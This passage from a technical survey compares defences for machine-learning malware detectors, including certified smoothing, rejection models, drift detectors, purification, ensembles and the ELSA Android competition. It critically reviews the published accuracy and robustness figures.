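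Demontis and colleagues mention that a detector could also constrain the attacker by extracting features only from code that the app can reach through its function calls. Unused code would then have no effect on the score, so the attacker would have to change code that runs, where each addition might disrupt the app or introduce further features. But some apps choose which functions to call only while running, so static analysis could also miss code that runs.

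## Guarantees from smoothed classifiers

A monotonic classifier can guarantee that no allowed addition will hide a detected program, but the guarantee fails if the attacker can lower a feature's value. Smoothing offers a guarantee that assumes nothing about which edits an attacker would choose, but it holds only up to a stated amount of change.

A smoothed classifier makes many reduced versions of a file, each with most of the content missing, and runs an ordinary model, called the base classifier, on every one. Each answer counts as a vote. A small change to the file affects only some of the reduced versions, so it can change only some of the votes. If the original winning margin was large enough, no change of that size can reverse the result. Developers train the base classifier on reduced files too, because a model trained on whole files usually does badly on reduced ones.

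The certified radius of a file is the largest change for which the proof holds. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test files that the detector labels correctly and that have a certified radius at least that large. It usually covers both benign files and malware, and files that the detector misclassifies even without an attack lower it.

### Deleting bytes at random

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) introduced a smoothed version of MalConv. It measures change by edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one file into another. The detector classifies many reduced versions of a file, each made by deleting each byte independently with probability *p*, and counts each result as a vote. At *p* = 99.5%, each vote on a 1 MB file is based on about 5,000 scattered bytes. The detector uses 1,000 votes to reach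 a verdict and another 4,000 to calculate the certificate.

The proof is easiest to follow for substitutions. Suppose an attacker replaces *r* bytes. With probability *p*ʳ, the random deletion removes all of them, and the remainder is the same as it would have been for the original file. Only the other 1 − *p*ʳ of reduced versions can differ. If a share μ of the votes on the original file said malware, the share for the altered file is therefore at least

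μ − (1 − *p*ʳ).

The verdict holds while this lower bound on the share of malware votes is at least one half. With μ = 0.99, *p* = 0.995 and *r* = 128, *p*ʳ is about 0.526, so at least 51.6% of votes are still for malware. Huang and colleagues prove that insertions and deletions cannot lower the bound further, so the certificate covers any mix of 128 edits. Checking every such file would take more than 10³⁰⁸ queries.

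Even a unanimous vote has a limited certified radius *r*, because *p*ʳ must stay above one half, where *p* is the deletion rate. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the limit is 138 bytes. Deleting more raises the limit but leaves the base classifier fewer bytes to classify.

The table shows results on two collections of Windows files, Sleipnir2 (about 70,000 files) and VTFeed (about 278,000). Huang and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier wrongly flagged 0.5% of benign files.

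| Dataset | Deletion rate | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | No smoothing | 98.9% | – | – |
| Sleipnir2 | 97% | 97.4% | 22 bytes | 22 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 68 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 138 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 692 bytes |
| VTFeed | No smoothing | 98.9% | – | – |
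| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 bytes | 22 bytes |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes | 68 bytes |

The median radius is at or near the maximum in every row, so the deletion rate limits the certificates more than the model's confidence does. At a 99.5% deletion rate, certified accuracy on Sleipnir2 was 91% at a radius of 128 bytes. The median radius of 137 bytes was only about 0.06% of the file.

A detector can work with so little of each file partly because 1,000 votes at a 99.5% deletion rate together cover more than 99% of the bytes. Huang and colleagues also suggest that signs of malware often recur throughout a file. The loss in clean performance depends heavily on the data. A 99% deletion rate lowered accuracy by less than one point on Sleipnir2 but by 12 points on VTFeed. All of Sleipnir2's benign files come from one Windows 7 set-up, which may make them easier to tell from malware.

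Defenders can also give malware a larger radius by accepting a smaller one for benign files. Huang and colleagues lowered the share of malware votes needed for a detection from 50% to 5%, and made the base classifier stricter to keep the false-positive rate at 0.5%. The median radius rose from 137 to 578 bytes for malware and fell to 10 bytes for benign files. The detector still caught about 93% of unaltered malware. This is sensible because malware authors rarely want a harmless program flagged.

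RS-Del's certificates are statistical, because the detector estimates μ from a sample of votes, and each certificate holds with at least 95% confidence. Voting is also slow. Making 1,000 reduced versions of a 1 MB file took about ten seconds on a desktop computer with unoptimised code.

### Voting on separate chunks

Random deletion works poorly against a large block of added content, because some of the added bytes remain in almost every reduced version of the file. Chunk-based smoothing instead divides the file into consecutive pieces and bases each vote on one piece, so an altered block can affect only the votes for the pieces it overlaps.

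*DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023) develops a design of this kind that divides a 2 MB input into between 4 and 24 windows. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) uses much smaller chunks, of 512 to 4,096 bytes. Both designs classify every piece, so their certificates involve no sampling error.

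Suppose a file has 20 chunks, of which 15 vote malware and 5 vote benign. A change that touches *k* chunks can at worst turn *k* malware votes into benign ones. The malware verdict keeps its majority while

15 − *k* > 5 + *k*,

which means *k* can be at most 4. With *k* = 4 the vote is at worst 11 to 9, and with *k* = 5 it could be a 10–10 tie. Both studies count ties as malware, so their detectors would also withstand *k* = 5.

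Let *p* now be the length in bytes of one continuous change and *z* the chunk size in bytes. The change touches at most ⌈*p*/*z*⌉ + 1 chunks, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and the extra chunk accounts for a change that straddles a boundary. With 512-byte chunks, *k* = 4 allows a change of 1,536 bytes, or 15% of this 10,240-byte file.

The certificate is much weaker if the changes are scattered, because a single altered byte counts as much as a fully rewritten chunk. RS-Del's radius is smaller, but it holds wherever the edits are in the file.

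### Files that grow

Inserting a byte shifts every byte after it. This is not a problem for RS-Del, which counts the insertion as one edit wherever it occurs. In methods that split the file into chunks, however, an insertion near the start could change the contents of every later chunk.

Gibert and colleagues deal with this by padding the headers and each section of the program with zeros until they fill a whole number of chunks. Adding content to one section then leaves the chunks in the others unchanged. New chunks also do less harm than altered ones, because they add benign votes without removing malware votes. In the example, nine new chunks all classified as benign would still leave malware ahead by 15 votes to 14.

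The formula for insertions requires a margin of ⌈*p*/*z*⌉ + 1 votes, which seems to be one too few in some cases. If a section's last chunk is partly padding, content added there can reverse that chunk's vote, which reduces the margin by two votes, and also create ⌈*p*/*z*⌉ new chunks, each of which can reduce it by one. The margin can then shrink by ⌈*p*/*z*⌉ + 2 votes. The difference of one vote could matter in a very small file, but it hardly matters in a file with hundreds of chunks.

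DRSM pads or cuts every file to 2 MB. Content added at the end of a short file replaces padding, so the certificate can cover it like any other overwritten block. Content inserted in the middle shifts later bytes across window boundaries, which changes additional windows that the certificate's formula does not count.

### Certified accuracy of the chunk designs

Gibert and colleagues used 77,102 Windows files of up to 1 MB from the BODMAS dataset, and tested on the most recent ones. The smoothed classifier, with MalConv as its base and 512-byte chunks, had a clean accuracy of 96.1%, compared with 97.0% for ordinary MalConv. The table gives certified accuracy for one block of replaced or inserted content.

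| Size of the block, as a share of the original file | Replaced content | Inserted content |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.4% | 95.8% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 30% | 80.5% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 90% | 0% | 43.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

These certificates cover far larger changes than RS-Del's, but of a narrower kind. Small chunks generally worked better, because a short file cut into large chunks produces few votes. A 10,000-byte file cut into 4,096-byte chunks produces only three votes, and a change across one boundary can reverse two of them.

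The loss of accuracy on unattacked files is less certain than the MalConv figures suggest. With another network, AvastConv, the chunk-based detector was 96.2% accurate on the test files but 86.9% accurate on the validation files, where the undefended network reached 98.4%. Neither chunk study fixes the false-positive rate, so the accuracies do not show how well the detectors would perform if few false positives were allowed.

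Saha and colleagues tested DRSM on recent benign programs and malware collected in 2022. The certified accuracies below are for changes that touch at most two windows. Each window is 2 MB divided by the number of windows.

| Detector | Window size | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | – | 98.6% | – |
| DRSM, 4 windows | 512 KB | 98.2% | 12.2% |
| DRSM, 8 windows | 256 KB | 97.8% | 40.9% |
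| DRSM, 16 windows | 128 KB | 93.3% | 49.2% |
| DRSM, 24 windows | about 85 KB | 90.2% | 54.0% |

Using more windows seems to make the detector more robust, but part of the gain comes from an easier test, because two windows are half the input in the 4-window model and only a twelfth of it in the 24-window model. Using more windows also lowers clean accuracy, which Saha and colleagues attribute to smaller windows often containing too little evidence for a stable prediction.

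### Certified and observed robustness

Running attacks on a detector gives an upper bound on its true robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is a lower bound that holds against every attack within the stated limit, even if the attacker has full knowledge of the model and unlimited computing power. If both figures cover the same files and the same kind of change, the true robust accuracy lies between them.

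Gibert and colleagues report both for 500 malicious files. The table gives the share detected by the MalConv versions, again with 512-byte chunks.

| Attack | Undefended, observed | Chunk-based, observed | Chunk-based, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 96.8% | – |
| Appended content and unused space, 10,000 bytes | 85.0% | 95.8% | 95.4% |
| Shifted content, 4,096 bytes | 35.6% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
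| GAMMA, a published black-box attack | 26.2% | 96.2% | 93.4% |
| Enlarged sections | 22.2% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| All combined | 33.0% | 85.2% | 81.6% |

For the combined attack, the two bounds are only 3.6 points apart. If the certificates are correct, even a perfect search using changes of the same size and location could evade the detector with at most 18 more of the 500 files, a limit that attack results alone could not establish.

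The benefit depends on the network. With MalConvGCT, a later version of MalConv, the undefended detector caught 81.0% of malware under the combined attack. The chunk-based detector caught 83.0% and had a certified accuracy of 69.6%.

The same study reports that RS-Del with MalConv caught only 66.0% of malware under the combined attack. This comparison is unfair to RS-Del because Gibert and colleagues deleted 3% of bytes and took 20 votes. At that deletion rate, RS-Del cannot certify robustness to even one changed byte. Huang and colleagues ran their own attacks at a 97% deletion rate, so the difference may come from a mix-up between the share deleted and the share kept.

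Observed robustness and certified accuracy can also differ because they are calculated over different sets of samples. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study from a neighbouring field, observed robustness exceeded certified accuracy in every test, by up to 30 points. But observed robustness was calculated only over samples that the model classified correctly before the attack, while certified accuracy was calculated over all samples.

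### Do small certificates matter?

Nasr and colleagues argue that malware authors need not keep their changes small, which is the main objection to these certificates. Huang and colleagues defend edit distance as a rough measure of an attacker's effort, because many attacks make local edits one after another, so more edits take more steps. They concede that certifying against changes of thousands or millions of bytes remains an open problem.

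The paper's attack tests used 500 files from Sleipnir2 and 100 from VTFeed. Each file was attacked five times, and the attack counted as successful if any attempt evaded the detector. The deletion rate was 97%, which gives a certified radius of at most 22 bytes. Each pair of success rates lists Sleipnir2 first and VTFeed second, and the sizes are medians on Sleipnir2.

| Attack | Size of the change | Success, undefended | Success, RS-Del |
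|---|---|---|---|
| Header fields | 17 bytes | 0.6% / 1.0% | 0% / 0% |
| Unused header bytes | 58 bytes | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Moved code, white-box | 17.2 KB | 73.8% / 94.1% | 56.7% / 74.5% |
| Unused file space, white-box | 34.7 KB | 57.9% / 96.0% | 85.3% / 43.9% |
| GAMMA | 2.1 MB | 99.2% / 76.2% | 54.1% / 100% |

At this deletion rate or higher, RS-Del can certify only against small attacks, which hardly ever worked on the undefended model. The attacks that did work changed hundreds or thousands of times more bytes.

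One reply is that a certificate rules out every attack that changes few enough bytes, including attacks nobody has tried yet. Gibert and colleagues note that earlier attacks evaded undefended networks with a few hundred bytes, which is within the 578-byte median radius that RS-Del reached for malware. Huang and colleagues examined a set of YARA rules, a common format for malware signatures, and found that 83% of the matches were triggered by fewer than 128 bytes. Evading most of these rules would therefore take only a small edit, which makes 128 bytes a meaningful distance for signatures. The finding does not show how large an edit an attacker needs to evade a classifier.

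Another reply is that smoothing often helps well beyond the certified limit, but the evidence for RS-Del is mixed. RS-Del reduced the success rate of the moved-code attack by about 17 to 20 percentage points on both datasets. However, the attack on unused file space and GAMMA each succeeded more often against RS-Del than against the undefended model on one of the datasets. RS-Del was more effective against files made to evade the undefended model. Fewer than 3% of these also evaded RS-Del, except for GAMMA's files, of which at least 99% did.

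The results for DRSM are more consistent. Saha and colleagues attacked 200 malicious files that each model had detected. A white-box attack that moves code around the whole file, which the certificate does not cover, succeeded 89.5% of the time against MalConv and between 1% and 42% of the time against the DRSM models. With 16 or more windows, no white-box attack succeeded more than about 5% of the time. They adapted the attacks to target the base classifier because the vote has no useful gradient, and a different way of attacking the vote might succeed more often.

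Gibert and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can defeat chunk-based smoothing by adding about as much content as the file already contains, so that the added chunks outvote the original ones. Detection fell sharply when they tested this. GAMMA's 2.1 MB median suggests that additions on this scale are practical. The defence still forces an attacker to make much larger changes, but a larger file may matter little to a malware author.

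### Work since 2025

RS-Del uses the same deletion rate for every file, although a long file can usually lose a larger share of its content than a short one. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) instead raises the deletion rate with the input's length. In the basic version, each vote on a long input uses roughly the same amount of content regardless of length. The proof is harder because an insertion changes the length and therefore the deletion rate.

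Compared with earlier smoothing methods, those in *AdaptDel* increased the average certified radius by more than 50% on four text-classification tasks and lowered clean accuracy by at most two points. They may suit malware detection because program sizes vary widely, but the paper tests them only on text.

Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) apply smoothing to EMBER features instead of bytes in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*. They divide the 2,381 features into groups of about 50, set a fifth of the groups to zero at random, and add random noise to a tenth of the remaining features. Boosted trees then vote on 50 such versions. The certified radius is

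*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*ₗ),

where σ is the noise level, *p*ₗ is a cautious estimate of the majority's share of the vote, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In their example, 90 of 100 votes say malware, *p*ₗ is about 0.78 and σ is 0.3, which gives a radius of about 0.23.

This certificate is doubtful. The formula comes from a proof for classifiers that add normally distributed noise to every feature, but this classifier adds noise to only a few and sets others to zero. The radius is also a distance between feature vectors, which is hard to relate to changes in a program. For example, EMBER's features include the file size. If that feature keeps its original scale, adding one byte moves the vector by 1, well outside a radius of 0.23.

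The attack results are also inconclusive. Giri and colleagues used a tool that rewrites a program's code without changing what it does, but the undefended tree-based model caught 99.80% of the rewritten malware and the smoothed one 99.86%. A clear gap appeared only when the researchers also corrupted the features at random. With 40% of the feature groups corrupted, the undefended model caught 84.1% and the smoothed one 99.6%. The smoothed model had trained on similar corruption, so this result measures resistance to familiar noise more than to an attacker.

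These methods do not extend easily to Android. RS-Del can in principle work on executable files of any format, but many Android detectors classify a set of extracted strings, which has no order to divide into chunks. The recent Android guarantee from Herzog and colleagues relies on a monotonic classifier instead.

Dynamic detectors need a different approach, because a program with most of its bytes missing generally cannot run. Huang and colleagues suggest running the whole program first and deleting entries from the recorded sequence of function calls. The certificate would then hold up to a set number of added, removed or replaced calls. Programs can make thousands of calls, so a small certified radius would face the same objection as it does for bytes.

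## Rejecting altered inputs and combining models

A smoothed classifier runs one model on many reduced copies of a file. Other defences keep the file whole and add more models, which may flag inputs that look altered, try to undo the alteration before classification, or classify the program themselves.

### A second model that flags suspicious inputs

Let *f* be the malware classifier and *g* a second model that scores how suspicious an input looks, with its own threshold τ. Li, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *PAD*, combine the two as follows:

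- If *g*(*x*) ≤ τ, the verdict of *f* stands.
- If *g*(*x*) > τ and *f* labels the app malware, the verdict is malware.
- If *g*(*x*) > τ and *f* labels the app benign, the verdict is "not sure", and the app needs further analysis.

The defender usually sets τ so that *g* flags about 5% of ordinary apps. A service that scans 100,000 apps a day could then have up to 5,000 of them waiting for an analyst. Treating every flagged app as malware avoids the wait but causes more false alarms.

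Li and colleagues compared four designs built around the same neural network:

- KDE (kernel density estimation) compares the values in the network's last hidden layer with those of ordinary apps and flags outliers.
- DLA (dense layer analysis) uses the values in all the hidden layers and learns to tell ordinary apps from adversarial examples.
- DNN+ adds a third class, for adversarial examples, to the network itself.
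- ICNN (input convex neural network) is a separate network that reads the app's features. It learns to tell ordinary apps from copies in which at least half the features, chosen at random, have their highest value.

The table shows the share of malicious apps in the DREBIN collection that each defence caught when the attacker did not know about the second model. PAD-SMA is Li and colleagues' own defence. Mimicry makes an app's features resemble those of benign apps. MaxMA and SMA each combine several white-box attacks.

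| Attack | KDE | DLA | DNN+ | ICNN | PAD-SMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 96.8% | 97.0% | 96.6% | 97.6% |
| Mimicry, 1 benign app | 56.6% | 55.8% | 58.2% | 54.9% | 94.2% |
| Mimicry, 30 benign apps | 10.6% | 10.6% | 12.8% | 10.0% | 81.3% |
| MaxMA | 96.5% | 96.8% | 29.6% | 96.6% | 97.6% |
| SMA | 32.1% | 27.8% | 31.2% | 32.4% | 94.3% |

MaxMA makes large changes, and three of the four simpler designs caught almost all of the apps it altered. Attacks that stopped as soon as they fooled the classifier made small changes and got past all four. Li and colleagues attribute this to how the second models work. KDE flags values far from the normal range, DLA and DNN+ learned from MaxMA's heavily altered examples, and ICNN learned from apps with half their features overwritten, so none of them learned to recognise slightly altered apps.

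### PAD

PAD (Principled Adversarial Malware Detection) trains the classifier and an ICNN together, against a simulated attacker who tries to evade both. Let *F*(*x*′) be the classifier's loss on an altered malicious app, which is high when the classifier is wrong. The simulated attacker looks for the *x*′ that maximises

*F*(*x*′) − λ*g*(*x*′),

where λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding suspicion. Training then adjusts both models to resist the result.

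The formula is meant to make the attacker's search easier to analyse. An ordinary network's loss can have many peaks, so a search may stop at a low one. An ICNN's score is convex, so it curves upwards like a bowl. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting enough of this score from a smooth loss leaves a surface with a single peak. This holds when *L* < λ*M*, where *L* is the upper limit on how quickly the slope of *F* can change and *M* is the least curvature of *g*.

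They also prove a limit on how far the search can fall short. After *T* steps over *d* features, the share of the possible gain that the search has missed is at most

exp(−*rT*/*d*),

where *r* depends on the curvature of the two models and cannot exceed 1. This guarantee is very weak at realistic sizes. With 10,000 features and 100 steps, the limit is at least exp(−0.01), or about 0.99, so the search could miss 99% of the possible gain without contradicting the theorem. The single-peak condition did not fully hold either. Li and colleagues measured the curvature on 100 samples from each of two collections, and on one of them, Malscan, some directions still curved upwards.

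PAD also ignores the dependencies between features during training. Li and colleagues argue that a model that resists the best attack that ignores these dependencies must also resist the best attack that respects them. This holds only if training finds the best unrestricted attack and the model resists it.

In tests on Malscan, a collection of about 23,000 apps from 2011 to 2018, PAD-SMA had an accuracy of at least 83.45% under 27 attacks, excluding Mimicry attacks guided by ten or more benign apps. Mimicry attacks guided by 30 benign apps reduced accuracy to 65.45%, even though the attacker did not know about the second model.

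PAD lowered accuracy on unaltered apps by at most 2.16 points before the second model rejected any apps, but it raised the false-positive rate from 0.45% to 2.36% on the DREBIN collection and from 2.73% to 8.58% on Malscan. Rejecting more suspicious apps also reduced performance on DREBIN. When the threshold rose from flagging 1% of apps to flagging 10%, the F1 score on the remaining apps fell from 90.8% to 79.5%. Li and colleagues explain that adversarial training had taught the second model to treat ordinary malware as suspicious, so the malware it let through was mostly the hardest to recognise.

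### Testing with adaptive attacks

An attack that ignores the second model is called oblivious. An adaptive attack targets the whole defence, so it searches for an app that *f* labels benign and *g* does not flag. Testing with an oblivious attack shows only whether *g* flags apps that were altered to evade *f*. Real attackers may read about a defence or notice that their altered apps are being rejected, so a defence that depends on their ignorance may stop working.

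Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested PAD and seven other models with adaptive attacks, in work released in 2025 and published in 2026. Their white-box attack looks for the fewest feature changes that evade both models. They ran it on Malscan apps with 10,000 yes/no features, and counted an app as detected if the second model flagged it. They report attacking 3,104 malicious test apps, but they also say the test set held a fifth of the collection's malware, which would be only about 2,300 apps.

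The false-positive rates below also count flagged apps as malware. AT-rFGSM and AT-MaxMA use adversarial training without a second model.

| Defence | False positives | Oblivious attack | Adaptive, up to 10 changes | Adaptive, up to 50 changes | Adaptive, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | – | 94.8% | 100% | 100% |
| KDE | 5.5% | 91.8% | 93.1% | 100% | 100% |
| DLA | 4.3% | 94.2% | 91.2% | 100% | 100% |
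| DNN+ | 6.2% | 61.4% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ICNN | 10.6% | 97.9% | 94.8% | 100% | 100% |
| AT-rFGSM | 6.5% | – | 51.4% | 92.0% | 99.5% |
| AT-MaxMA | 9.6% | – | 23.3% | 65.2% | 96.6% |
| PAD-SMA | 10.4% | 3.3% | 36.3% | 89.8% | 94.6% |

The four simpler second models added almost no protection over the undefended network and raised more false alarms. Adaptive attacks evaded them more than 90% of the time with at most ten changes, and half of the attacks needed no more than four.

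PAD-SMA shows most clearly why adaptive tests matter. The oblivious attack succeeded 3.32% of the time and the adaptive one 94.56%. The success rate also depends on whether flagged apps are counted. The second model flagged 96.68% of the apps in the oblivious attack, and if these are left out, the attack's success rate is 100%.

Much of PAD-SMA's apparent robustness came from weak tests. PAD's claimed accuracy of at least 83.45% implies that earlier attacks succeeded no more than 16.55% of the time. But when Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran six older types of attack with up to 10,000 steps each and a better way of converting the results into yes/no features, the attacks succeeded between 36.8% and 79.9% of the time. The new attack added about 15 points to the best of these results.

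The comparison with AT-MaxMA also raises doubts about how much the second model helps. AT-MaxMA was harder to evade at both 10 and 50 changes and had slightly fewer false positives. PAD-SMA did better, by two points, only when changes were unlimited. Both defences flagged about a tenth of benign apps, which is far too many for normal use. In the earlier example of 100,000 files, 100 of them malicious, PAD-SMA would raise more than 10,000 false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce them but probably make evasion easier.

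The tests altered feature vectors, and a vector with unlimited changes may not be realizable, so the 94.56% success rate may not predict how well real attacks would do. This does little to restore confidence in PAD, because the attack already succeeded 89.79% of the time with at most 50 changes. The repaired PK-Greedy attack changed 20 to 27 features on average in apps that still ran, so changes on that scale are possible in practice. The limitation matters even less for KDE, DLA, DNN+ and ICNN, where a handful of changes was usually enough.

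Even a few changes can be impossible, however, if one of them removes something the app needs, so only tests on working apps would settle the question. Li and colleagues compared PAD-SMA with antivirus products on altered apps. It did better than some, including Symantec, about as well as Microsoft, and worse than Avira and ESET-NOD32. PAD was at a disadvantage because the attacker knew its features but not those of the products. But this comparison came before the stronger attack, so it doesn't show how PAD would do against working apps designed to evade both of its models.

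### Drift detectors as a second check

Some companies may already have a second model, a drift detector, which looks for programs that differ from the training data so that analysts can check them and the classifier can learn from them. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) of the University of Toronto studied whether evasion attacks also get past such a detector.

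In this set-up, analysts inspect the 500 most unusual programs in a month's collection and block any malware they find. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the program benign and the program stays out of those 500. The attacker knows the features and a tenth of the training programs, and attacks surrogate models trained on those programs. The same change has to work on all malware and may only increase feature values. On the Windows data, the attacker can change 17 of the 2,381 features.

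Yang and colleagues tested two drift detectors, CADE and Transcendent. CADE compresses each program into a short list of numbers and flags it as drifting if it is far from the centre of every class. In their setup, Transcendent uses a program's distance from the boundary between malware and benign software, so a program deep on the benign side counts as typical of benign software, however unusual it is in other ways.

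This difference strongly affected the results. Against the classifier alone, bigger changes generally worked better. With CADE added, enlarging an already large change could lower the overall success rate, because the program moved away from the centre of the benign class and looked unusual. Transcendent lacked this advantage, since the same change could move a program further from the boundary and make it look more typical. Against Transcendent, attacks with large changes therefore did better when designed on a surrogate classifier than on a surrogate of CADE's compression model.

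CADE did well against large changes, as did KDE and ICNN, which missed small ones. It may still be useful, because an attacker has to change a program enough to fool the classifier without making it stand out. But the result assumes a lot of inspection. Analysts would check about 8% of the 6,212 files in the Windows collection for the test month, and about 12% on Android. A company with fewer analysts would catch less.

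### Cleaning inputs before classification

Purification is meant to remove an attacker's changes before the input reaches the classifier. If it works, the classifier can stay as it is and nobody has to decide what to do with flagged apps.

Purification comes from image recognition, where a purifier can smooth out small disturbances in pixel values. *MalPurifier* (2023) adapts it to Android malware and explains that the image methods do not carry over easily because app features are discrete and number in the thousands. A slightly wrong pixel hardly matters, but a purifier for yes/no features has to determine whether each feature belongs to the original app. If it wrongly deletes a permission or adds a suspicious function call, it may change the classification of an unaltered app.

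*MalPurifier* trains its purifier on malware altered to different degrees, from no change to the worst case an attack can find. This range is meant to prepare the purifier for unfamiliar attacks. Including unaltered apps should also teach it to leave ordinary apps unchanged, and including lightly altered ones addresses the gap that made KDE, DLA and ICNN easy to evade.

Purification, however, can help only where altered malware still looks different from benign software. If adding features to a malicious app gives it exactly the same feature vector as a real benign app, the purifier must return the same output for both, and the classifier will get one of them wrong. An adaptive attack would also treat the purifier and the classifier as one model and look for changes that survive cleaning. Li and colleagues list input transformation among several early kinds of defence, most of which attackers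 have since broken.

### Averaging several models

An ensemble combines the outputs of several classifiers, often by averaging their scores. An app that evades one classifier may not evade another.

Combining models helps mainly against an attacker who targets only one of them. An attacker who can see the ensemble's average score can lower it without having to fool every model. For example, if two networks give an app scores of 0.7 and 0.1, the average is 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the ensemble labels the app benign even though one network still classifies it as malware.

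Irawan and Atmajaya (2026), in *Rapid degradation of linear Android Malware detection under white-box feature-space perturbations*, tested two linear detectors and a simple ensemble of both on about 100,000 Android apps. White-box attacks lowered F1 scores by 68% to 84%. The ensemble improved robustness only marginally, which is unsurprising because two linear models trained on the same features may well share weaknesses. The attacks could shift every feature by up to 0.1. If a feature records only whether something is present, no real app could have the resulting fractional value.

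### The ELSA benchmark

Most of the studies so far use their own data and attacks. ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, created a common test for Android detectors, which served as a competition at a 2025 conference on secure machine learning. Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues, in *Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*, describe its purpose as comparing detectors in a realistic setting. It has three tracks, which participants can enter separately:

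- Track 1 alters feature vectors. The attack may change up to 25, 50 or 100 DREBIN features, under restrictions meant to preserve the app's malicious behaviour.
- Track 2 alters the apps themselves. The attacker does not know the detector or its features.
- Track 3 has no attacker and measures how well a detector copes with drift.

Detectors in Tracks 1 and 2 must wrongly flag no more than 1% of benign test apps. They may use only static features and may not use signatures or lists of known programs. The training set has 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, while the test apps date from January 2020 to June 2022, so every detector also faces some drift. Tracks 1 and 2 use 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious test apps.

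ELSA counts an app as malware if at least ten VirusTotal engines flag it and as benign if none do. It left out apps flagged by one to nine engines, so its test, like the first edition of EMBER, has no doubtful cases.

The table gives detection rates for the Track 1 entrants, two of which were baselines. SVM-CB limits the weight of features whose connection with malware changes over time. It was entered with two settings, which scored the same. C-PCT is a neural network trained on apps in stages, using a method meant to preserve its earlier correct predictions.

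| Detector | False positives | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |
| Sec-SVM (baseline) | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| SVM-CB | 0.82% | 75.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| C-PCT | 0.40% | 59.6% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| DREBIN (baseline) | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% |

*DeepTrust* reports a 266% lead over the next-best detector, Sec-SVM. That is a relative gain. At 100 changes, DeepTrust caught 249 of the 1,250 malicious apps (19.9%), compared with 68 (5.4%) for Sec-SVM, so it still missed about four out of five.

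The detectors also used different shares of the permitted false positives. DeepTrust wrongly flagged 49 of the 5,000 benign apps, one fewer than the maximum, while Sec-SVM flagged 22. A lower threshold might have improved Sec-SVM's results. DeepTrust's developers set its thresholds by hand to meet the limit. With only 49 errors, its actual false-positive rate could be from about 0.7% to 1.3%.

The results for the other tracks were quite different. The Track 3 score summarises the F1 score over four test periods.

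| Detector | Track 2, no attack | Track 2, altered apps | Track 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 77.7% (not an official entry) | 78.2% |
| C-PCT | 59.2% | 35.8% | 61.6% |
| Sec-SVM (baseline) | 75.4% | 11.7% | 77.1% |
| SVM-CB | 75.4% | 4.9% | 76.0% |
| DREBIN (baseline) | 77.3% | 3.8% | 79.3% |
| DREBIN with fewer features | – | – | 68.7% |

The original DREBIN classifier performed best under drift, but it detected none of the malware with 100 altered features. Good performance on new apps therefore does not indicate robustness to evasion.

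DeepTrust lost only eight detections in Track 2, where the attack altered real apps. That is much better than its Track 1 result, but the Track 2 attacker knew less and also had to produce a real app. The results do not show which of these differences explains the better result.

### How DeepTrust works

DeepTrust uses two neural networks with the same structure but different training. The stronger one had intensive adversarial training with up to 100 changed features. The developers also averaged each of its training labels with a random forest's score, so a malicious app, normally labelled 1, was labelled 0.9 if the forest gave it 0.8. The weaker network had lighter adversarial training and raises fewer false alarms.

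The networks run in sequence:

1. If the stronger network gives the app a score of at least 0.78, the verdict is malware.
2. Otherwise, if the weaker network gives it at least 0.5, the verdict is malware.
3. Otherwise, an anomaly detector trained on benign apps determines which network's score is final. If it is the weaker network's, the verdict is benign, because that score is below 0.5. If it is the stronger network's, the verdict is malware at 0.5 or above.

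The attacker's main obstacle is having to lower the scores of two differently trained networks. The developers argue that returning to the stronger network in the last step forces the attacker to adapt a third time. But that network gives the same score as it did in the first step, so the last step only applies a stricter test to it.

To compare sequences with averages, the developers paired an ordinary network with several others. They used a simpler sequence, without the anomaly detector or the 1% limit. The table shows the pair whose scores were least alike. The second network in that pair was adversarially trained with up to 75 changes.

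| Detector | False positives | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.38% | 75.4% | 15.3% | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Adversarially trained network | 1.06% | 81.4% | 31.4% | 17.3% | 10.0% |
| Average of the two | 0.52% | 79.6% | 21.3% | 14.0% | 5.8% |
| Sequence | 1.66% | 85.0% | 40.1% | 19.5% | 10.6% |

Averaging did worse under attack than using the adversarially trained network alone, because a low score from the ordinary network could cancel out a high one from the other. The sequence avoids this because, with the thresholds in this experiment, it effectively flags an app if either network gives it a score of at least 0.5.

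The same rule also explains the extra false positives, since a mistake by either network is enough for a false alarm. The sequence wrongly flagged three times as many benign apps as the average did. Lowering the average's threshold until it had the same false-positive rate would have made the comparison fairer and probably narrowed the gap.

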